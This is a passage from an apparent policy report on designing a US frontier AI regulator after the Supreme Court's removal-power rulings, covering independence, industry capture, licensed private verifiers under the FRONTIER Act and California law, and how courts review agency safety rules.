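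The same day, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to leave Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them "for cause." According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the majority placed the Fed among the bodies that do not exercise executive power. It held that Cook was entitled to notice of the charge and a chance to respond before her removal, and that the cause must show real unfitness for the post, not a wish for a "more congenial" replacement. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026) reports that Roberts justified treating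 the Fed differently by recalling the "ruinous financial panics" that followed when the country last gave up an independent central bank.

Justice Clarence Thomas, one of the four dissenters, accused the majority of second-guessing the Constitution and denied that Cook's office was her "property" (Lucas, 2026, *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case*).

Cook's victory may not last. The Court only refused to lift an injunction while the lawsuit continues, and Trump may try to fire her again after giving proper notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads the ruling as holding that the Fed's removal protection is constitutional. But Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) notes that the government had conceded this point. A later administration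 could contest the point, and a single vote could change the outcome.

In *Slaughter*, Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power. He said the ruling did not decide the status of judges on "non-Article III" courts, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, which Congress created outside the life-tenured federal judiciary. Sotomayor doubted that the majority could justify an exception for them, since the Court has treated judging inside the executive branch as executive power. An agency cannot count on this exception just because it mostly hears cases. In December 2025 an appeals court held that the president could dismiss members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, and DLA Piper notes that the Supreme Court declined to review that decision the day after *Slaughter*.

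### What Congress could still use

The legally safest design is a body that only investigates and reports. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature." Congress could put a testing office in the legislative branch beside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. The office could examine any model that a developer handed over and publish what it found. If a developer refused, someone would have to sue or fine it, which is executive power. Even a purely investigative body may not be safe, because Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that the ruling may bring under presidential control.

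Fee funding also has firm legal support. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. A standing fee on frontier developers could protect an AI regulator from a hostile appropriations committee, but not from its own director. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, chosen by Trump, told the Federal Reserve that he needed no money for the next quarter.

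Congress clearly has the power to leave the regulator less discretion by writing the consequence into the statute, such as by making it illegal to release a model before an evaluation is on file. But the executive branch still enforces the law, and *Slaughter* repeats the Court's view that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue violators. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app by 19 January 2025 or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump took office the day after the deadline, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and extended the reprieve several times. Even so, Apple and Google kept the app out of their US stores for almost four weeks because they feared the law's penalties.

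A duty to give reasons imposes little burden, and *Slaughter* does not affect it. Congress could require the regulator to publish its staff's findings next to its decision, so anyone could see when a political appointee had overruled the testers. The duty would also have to cover exchanges with the White House, since a 2025 executive order extended White House review of major rules to many independent agencies. Requiring reasons for a dismissal has worked badly. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Trump removed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without notifying Congress in advance. A federal judge found that he had broken the law but would not reinstate those who had sued.

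Civil-service protection matters more for AI than for most subjects because career staff would run the tests. *Slaughter* does not settle whether presidents may dismiss these staff at will. Jones Day (2026) thinks the ruling could be used to argue that the president's removal power also covers civil servants and "inferior officers," who work under a more senior appointee. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad," although other precedents still protect federal workers.

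One of those precedents, from 1886, lets Congress protect inferior officers appointed by a department head. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be such an appointee. But in 2020 the Court said the exception covered inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority, which hardly fits someone who writes national safety rules. A president can also shrink the protected group. Gorsuch cites a 2026 regulation that moves tens of thousands more jobs into an unprotected category for policy work.

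State officials do not answer to the president, so *Slaughter* does not directly affect state regulators. They are more exposed to preemption. Within days of the decision, the FTC published a policy statement on AI. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, reports the commission's claim that Section 5 of its founding statute, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, could preempt certain state AI laws. The commission admitted that the statute has no express preemption clause. Branch also finds that the statement closely follows the White House's AI agenda, including an executive order against "woke AI" in government. This similarity is weak evidence of what *Slaughter* changed, because Trump had removed the commission's Democrats more than a year earlier. The statement also does not bind courts, which may well doubt that a general ban on deception displaces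 a state's safety law.

Finally, Congress can reserve a decision to federal judges, who have life tenure, as ARI proposes for all but the shortest emergency orders. This is the strongest available protection against a regulator that wants to punish a company. It does not help when a regulator fails to act, because judges cannot start a case themselves. Judges serving fixed terms on a specialist AI court might learn the subject faster, but their protection would depend on the answer to the question the Court left open about non-Article III judges.

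### A Federal Reserve for AI

Congress could give an AI regulator the Fed's long terms, independent income and narrow statutory goal, but that would not give it the Fed's legal exception. *Slaughter* ties the Fed's position to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy in the early republic without full presidential control. In an earlier interim order, the Court had called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity," according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. Those early banks are not a precedent for licensing dangerous technology, and a regulator that writes rules and punishes companies looks much more like the FTC.

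Congress could instead give AI oversight to the Fed, but that would be risky for the Fed. It can already impose penalties of up to $1 million a day, and Jones Day notes that justices in *Cook* questioned how much executive power it may exercise while its governors are protected from at-will removal. Power over AI companies would strengthen a future challenge to that protection, and both monetary policy and AI oversight might lose their independence.

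Justice Sotomayor asked why the founders' fear of political interference should matter only for monetary policy. An AI board could use that argument to defend its independence, but only three Supreme Court justices currently support it. Europe has no ready model of an independent AI regulator, because the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

Splitting the work between two branches of government might provide some of the same protection. A protected office in the legislative branch would test models and publish its findings, and an executive official would have to act on them or publicly explain why not. The president could still overrule the testers, but it would be hard to do so quietly.

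### Is insulation worth having?

Economists usually defend independence as a way to make promises believable. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that has promised low inflation is tempted to cut interest rates before an election, since jobs tend to appear before prices rise. Workers and firms come to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets more inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. An official whom the government cannot dismiss has less reason to cut rates before an election.

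A government's promise to stop unsafe models is hard to keep under political pressure. If the leading American model fails its evaluation in the week that a Chinese competitor launches, the president will want to allow its release anyway. Developers who foresee this will spend less on passing the evaluation, even if the situation never arises.

Insulation also guards against retaliation. Gorsuch, who voted to end the protection, warns that a business that has fallen out with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but not a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution from a third as well. He mentions the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who objected to a late-night host's remarks in 2025 and hinted at "additional work" for his agency if broadcasters did not act. In AI, the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model has already drawn an allegation of political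 motive. A regulator whom the president can fire will find such a charge hard to rebut, even if it is false.

Roberts argues against insulating agencies from the president because voters should know whom to blame "and whom to fire" when officials use power badly. He adds that agencies free of the president are still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over them. To support this, he quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the dissenters.

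Insulation also slows the correction of mistakes, a serious drawback in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly. A commissioner who took office in 2027 could still be applying that year's ideas about AI in 2033. The law also protects whoever holds the seat, even someone opposed to the agency's work. Humphrey despised much of what the FTC did, and for-cause protection was meant to keep him there against the wishes of a president who had just won an election. If Congress ever finds a lawful way to protect AI commissioners, the difficulty of correcting mistakes is the best reason to give them shorter terms than the FTC's.

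Central banks provide most of the evidence that independence works. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan reviewed 59 such studies in 2010 and found that journals had favoured positive results, but that an effect remained after correcting for this.

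Legal independence explains only part of why some central banks keep inflation low. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that it went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a better guide to inflation. Turkey's president removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021 while pressing for lower interest rates, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Legal protection can also fail without a dismissal. White House tapes show Richard Nixon pressing the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election.

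Adam Posen has argued that banks and other lenders, who dislike inflation, provide the political support that independent central banks depend on. If he is right, an independent AI regulator might lack similar support, because the richest interest group in AI may want a weaker regulator. The public can also check inflation against a central bank's target every month. Nobody publishes a monthly figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the public could not easily tell whether an independent AI regulator was doing its job.

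### Capture by industry

Making a regulator independent of the president does not protect it from industry influence, and may even increase that influence. Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that commissions start out vigorous but later come to protect the industry. Because they are independent of the president, they lack a powerful political ally and look for support from the companies they regulate.

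George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why companies can have more influence over regulation than the public does. A rule may be worth billions to a few companies but only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the companies hire lobbyists and the public hardly notices. Companies can also benefit from regulation that keeps out competitors. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

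A regulator can be captured without bribery if it depends on the industry for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing, or if its staff hope to work there. James Kwak describes a subtler form, "cultural capture," in which officials adopt the industry's outlook because they admire its people and move in the same circles. Frontier AI is a small field whose specialists often know one another, so cultural capture may matter more than lobbying.

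Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes regulators more lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that this leniency lowered the quality of the patents. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those interested in moving to private practice generally enforced the law more aggressively, apparently to show their skill. A long ban on joining the industry could therefore deter good recruits from an AI regulator for an uncertain gain. A shorter ban, with a rule that staff may not examine a company while discussing a job with it, would address the clearest conflict and deter fewer recruits.

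A second examiner may help more. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors who take turns examining the same banks. The federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as the state supervisors did. The study attributed the states' leniency partly to concern for the local economy and found no sign that supervisors' job prospects explained it. An AI law could also alternate examiners, for instance between CAISI and the NSA. The result also suggests caution about relying on California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters.

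The way an AI regulator is funded can also weaken its independence. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008, had supplied between 12% and 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Banks could switch regulators by changing their charter, so the office could lose income by being strict. There are so few frontier developers that each might supply a fifth of an AI regulator's fees. Congress could reduce this risk by making the fee compulsory, setting it by formula and giving developers no choice of regulator. The conflict of interest is greater for private verifiers whom the developers choose and pay.

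A regulator's other duties can also compromise its oversight. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department risks recreating that conflict, because the department's main job is to help American companies grow. A separate agency would avoid the conflict, though after *Slaughter* its head would still answer to a president who may want the same growth.

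Proving that an AI regulator had been captured would be difficult. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss, Daniel Carpenter asks for evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the shift. Without an agreed measure of how much AI risk is acceptable, critics and companies will disagree about whether policy has moved away from the public interest. Publishing test results, records of meetings with developers, and reasons for each departure from the staff's advice would at least give both sides the same facts.

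## Private verifiers and industry-run regulators

Private organizations already police several American industries. Accountants audit public companies, rating agencies grade bonds, and stockbrokers fund the body that disciplines them. In frontier AI, a private verifier could pay salaries that an ordinary federal agency can't match, and it could change its tests without publishing a draft rule and waiting for comments. According to Saxena, Rep. Sam Liccardo counts third-party auditing among the measures that both large developers and safety advocates already support.

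Supporters of "third-party auditing" can mean different things by the term. In an ordinary audit, the company chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether the company has kept the commitments in its own documents. The auditor can criticize the company or refuse to sign the report, but cannot order changes.

In a system of competing licensed verifiers, the government licenses the firms and can revoke their licences. Each developer picks a licensed firm and usually pays it. The verifier may also judge whether the developer's safety framework is good enough, but normally only the government can compel a change.

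A self-regulatory organization is a single body that every company in the industry must join. Members pay for it through compulsory dues and cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. It writes rules, inspects members for compliance, and can fine or expel them. A public agency reviews its decisions.

If a developer's framework promises one round of tests before each release to check whether the model would help with biological weapons, a compliance audit can confirm that the tests took place. Only someone with authority to judge the framework itself can object that one round is too few.

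### Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its framework. Very large developers, the bill's top tier, would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including risk from models that the developer uses only internally.

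To get a licence, a firm would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and procedures for following up on problems. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The government would therefore approve methods that private firms had devised.

Once a developer has retained an IVO, section 5 sets out a cycle:

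- The developer gives the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose narrow security rules, and the IVO's report must describe any material limits on access.
- At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
- The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
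- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Between reports, an IVO that no longer stands by an earlier favourable finding must tell the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can then consider an emergency order.

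The bill is weakest when an IVO finds a serious but not imminent problem. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting what it has done, but section 5 does not list ignoring a recommendation as a violation. A developer could propose a weak fix, receive an opinion calling it inadequate, publish the redacted report and carry on. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license," which might fill the gap, although the phrase may refer only to the verifiers' own failings. The Attorney General could seek an injunction against a company that breaks its own framework. The government would therefore have a clearer remedy when a developer breaks a strict framework than when it follows a lax one that meets the federal minimum.

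Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for tools to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. It defends the overall design by arguing that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods and that the government can drop those whose work fails in practice. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the fault and the developer failed to act. The rule is strict as written, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go years without anyone discovering its mistakes. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the licence is the main thing they stand to lose.

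The assessment duty would begin no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take a client, and would never begin if no firm qualified. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, whose own bill would give the job to the National Security Agency, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk.

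### What California enacted

California enacted two laws on private AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO). According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff and independence. An IVO may accept payment from a company it assesses if the payment is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

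Early versions of the bill were much stronger. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system if a state-approved private body had certified it. Another early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A different draft had a new state commission write the standards for auditors. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the commission would have set minimum standards for compliance with the law and advanced ones for systems that went substantially further. Legislators removed the commission and the legal protections. An audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 now counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not settle the case.

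AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or performs audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. Registered auditors may not review their own work or audit a company in which they have a compromising interest, and they must keep their evidence for ten years. The text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, whereas the enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

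Registration proves little about an auditor's skill. The auditor submits its contact details, its procedures, any certifications and a description of up to 500 words, and the law does not require the agency to test whether the auditor can do the work. SB 813's designation is supposed to identify competent auditors, but it is optional, so its value will depend on whether customers, insurers and courts care about it.

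Congress could also limit what states add to these laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the July FRONTIER text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning third-party audits, but Rep. Lori Trahan's revision would lift that limit for stricter laws.

### Regulatory markets, certificates and shared examination

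The FRONTIER Act's IVOs closely resemble the private regulators that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, governments would decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. With self-driving cars, for example, a government could set a maximum accident rate and check whether each regulator's clients stay within it. Frontier AI has no equivalent measure for its worst risks, so a government would have to judge the verifiers largely by their methods, and assessing methods is the work it hoped to delegate to them.

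Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Early drafts of SB 813 included a similar arrangement. The legal protection could attract companies without a mandate, but developers would then value the certificate mainly for that protection and would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

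ARI rejects any such protection for developers and doubts that a healthy market of verifiers will appear soon. Its plan has three phases. In the first, government examiners would do all the examinations. In the second, a government team and an accredited IVO of the developer's choice would both examine each area of risk. In the third, the developer would choose one IVO per area and the regulator would assign another, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. An area would move to the next phase only when the regulator certified that enough accredited firms existed. The government would keep doing some examinations in every phase so that its staff could still check the IVOs.

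Developers would pay the fees into a fund that the regulator runs, and a cap would limit how much of an IVO's revenue could come from one developer. The cap would be hard to set because there are so few frontier developers that even an IVO working for all of them would depend heavily on each.

The White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, relies on ordinary outside auditors. It gives nobody legal power to reject an auditor as too friendly to the company or to make the company act on an unfavorable report, but it could create work for audit firms before any statute does.

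| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker judges | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Whether the developer follows its framework | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Commerce secretary, clearly so only for imminent risk |
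| California's two laws | Developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | Controls needed to comply with state law, or wider risks | Nobody, under these laws |
| ARI, third phase | Developer picks one, regulator assigns another | Developers, through a public fund | Whether the developer follows its framework | Government |
| Self-regulatory organization | Nobody, since membership is compulsory | Members, through dues | Compliance with the organization's rules | The organization, subject to agency review |

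### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluter

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each hired its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system on 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

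About half the plants stayed under the old rules. The rest had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

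This is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their verifiers without further safeguards. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act includes no random assignment, central fund or rotation, though the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules could add some of them. The section does let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, which could work like the engineers' repeat measurements if officials used it often and unpredictably. ARI's central fund and second examiner are closer to the Gujarat reforms. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the reforms together, their main results can't show which ones an AI law could safely leave out.

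A second AI verifier could repeat a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, much as an engineer can remeasure smoke from a chimney. But the FRONTIER Act asks IVOs to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which a second verifier could not measure. Two honest firms might disagree, and a biased opinion would be hard to tell from an honest one. For that reason, ARI's decision to keep this judgment inside the government looks sensible.

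### Accountants and rating agencies

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects their work and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Public companies still choose and pay their auditors, through a committee of independent directors, but a compulsory fee on companies and brokers pays for the board.

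Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied whether these inspections help by comparing auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Some governments refused to let the board inspect audit firms on their territory, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. He found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

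The board still finds many poor audits. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, cheated by obtaining confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees it had hired. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator that inspects verifiers would need to keep its choice of cases secret from them, even though staff in the industry often move between employers.

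Credit rating agencies show how competition among private verifiers can weaken their standards. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have paid the agencies that rate their bonds, and they could shop among agencies for the high ratings that many investment rules required. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011).

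Fathom's argument assumes that competition makes verifiers better. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found the opposite among credit rating agencies in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As Fitch, the third-largest agency, gained market share, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less accurately. An agency's reputation for accuracy was worth less when it had to share future business with a rival. Competition improves quality when the customer wants quality, but a developer buying a compulsory assessment may want a quick and favourable one. ARI's second, government-assigned verifier would weaken the incentive to shop for one, because the developer could choose only one of the two verifiers.

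### Industries that police themselves

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Supporters of a "FINRA for AI" like FINRA's access to industry expertise and its independence from annual budget fights. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, describes how government control over this kind of body grew. In the 1930s, Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compared the government to a shotgun behind the door that he hoped nobody would have to use. Gaps in the exchanges' policing led Congress to expand the SEC's powers in 1975, and the SEC now reviews rules and punishments that it once left to the industry.

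FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009, a committee of its board found that FINRA had received several credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud but had not stopped it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again, and many who lost their jobs soon found work at another firm. Still, the study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, and AI developers publish nothing comparable about their safety failures.

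The nuclear industry is a more encouraging case. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives at their meetings, and a poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

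Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of poor operation, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC was also tightening its rules in those years, so INPO was not solely responsible for the drop. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO made a real difference, partly because the NRC backed it. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left.

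Peer inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO, the industry's peer inspection body, nor the NRC, the federal regulator, had noticed in time.

Rees's title refers to the utilities' dependence on each other, since another meltdown anywhere could have closed every American reactor. Frontier developers face a weaker threat, that a disaster at one might bring harsh rules for all. But most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies that could teach each other without losing business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so an engineer from one could hardly spend two weeks inside another. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent inspectors, like FINRA's.

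### How much power a private body may hold

The Constitution limits the power Congress can give private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a new law under which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. Private bodies may therefore help regulate if a public agency has authority over them and makes the final decision.

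The Court applied that rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission charges telephone companies a fee that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers. A private company estimates how much money the programme will need, and the commission uses the estimate to set the fee. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company only advises the commission, which makes the decision.

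*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC reviewed the merits. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional, because expulsion would put the firm out of business before any government official had examined the decision. The ruling was preliminary and did not stop FINRA from writing rules, inspecting firms or bringing ordinary disciplinary cases.

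The FRONTIER Act's IVOs look safe under these decisions, since they assess, recommend and refer, while the commerce secretary decides whether to stop a model. A self-regulatory organization that could block a release on its own authority would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. According to Cato's essay, loose supervision invites such a challenge, but close supervision brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. This problem is less serious for frontier AI than for stockbroking. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, whereas an AI body would seldom need to block a model, and a federal official could review each decision within days.

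The essay proposes several smaller private bodies, each overseen by an agency that already knows the subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common thresholds and minimum tests, and government agencies would keep the power to punish developers or block models. This arrangement would suit specialized models better than general ones, which would have to satisfy all of the bodies. There is also no obvious choice of agency to oversee loss-of-control risks, since no existing agency specializes in them.

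Private status gives only limited protection from politics. A president cannot directly dismiss a private verifier's staff, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* he can dismiss the officials who license it and review its work. Their replacements can then put pressure on the verifier, as happened at the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation that Congress set up outside the government but under SEC oversight. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 after the SEC's new chairman, a Trump appointee, asked her to resign.

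## How courts review a regulator's decisions

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs most federal agencies, limits what judges can review when a company challenges a federal safety rule. They examine whether the agency had the power to issue the rule, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, not whether they would have written the same rule.

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, and the Under Secretary for AI Security requires every frontier model to pass two tests of whether it helps with biological weapons before release. A developer thinks the second test is useless and sues.

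### From the complaint to the remedy

A developer challenging a rule must first show standing, which means a concrete injury that the rule causes and a court can remedy. Compliance costs are enough. A citizen who thinks the rule is too weak will struggle to show standing, because judges usually find a small increase in everyone's risk too speculative. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors challenging looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone lacked standing, since they neither prescribed nor used it. Courts also rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. They therefore correct an overly strict regulator more readily than a lax one. Statutory deadlines help a little, because a court can order an agency to do what a statute plainly requires.

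Congress should also specify when and where people can challenge a rule in court. The default time limit is six years, and under a 2024 decision, *Corner Post*, it starts only when the rule first injures the plaintiff. So a start-up founded in 2035 could challenge a rule from 2027. The Clean Air Act avoids this by setting a 60-day limit in most cases, and it sends challenges against national rules to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

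The agency then files its record, which contains the studies, comments and analyses it had when it decided. The judge normally works from that record without a trial, and the agency's lawyers cannot defend the rule with a reason they thought of later. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains these requirements as a partial substitute for expertise. A judge who cannot tell whether a technical decision is right can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. An AI regulator that relied on classified tests or trade secrets would have to put them in the record under seal.

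If the developer wins, the court can vacate the rule, which cancels it, or send it back to the agency while leaving it in force. Judges weigh how serious the error was against the disruption that vacating the rule would cause. Vacating the whole rule because the agency explained the second test badly would leave the public with no tests for a year or more. Congress could tell courts to keep a safety rule in force while the agency fixes a gap in its explanation.

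### Reasons and uncertain science

In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration repealed a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach, so the agency doubted that the rule would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious," the statutory phrase for an unreasoned decision, because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

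Under *State Farm*, an agency loses if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. It also loses if the explanation is too implausible to count as expert judgment. The test applies to repeals as well as new rules, so an administration that wanted to repeal AI safety rules would have to justify doing so.

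The Court deferred much more to an agency's predictions about uncertain science. *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, decided the same month, concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation, although no permanent store existed. The Court upheld the assumption without dissent because the commission had admitted the uncertainty and balanced its optimism with cautious assumptions elsewhere. It said that a court reviewing such predictions must be "at its most deferential."

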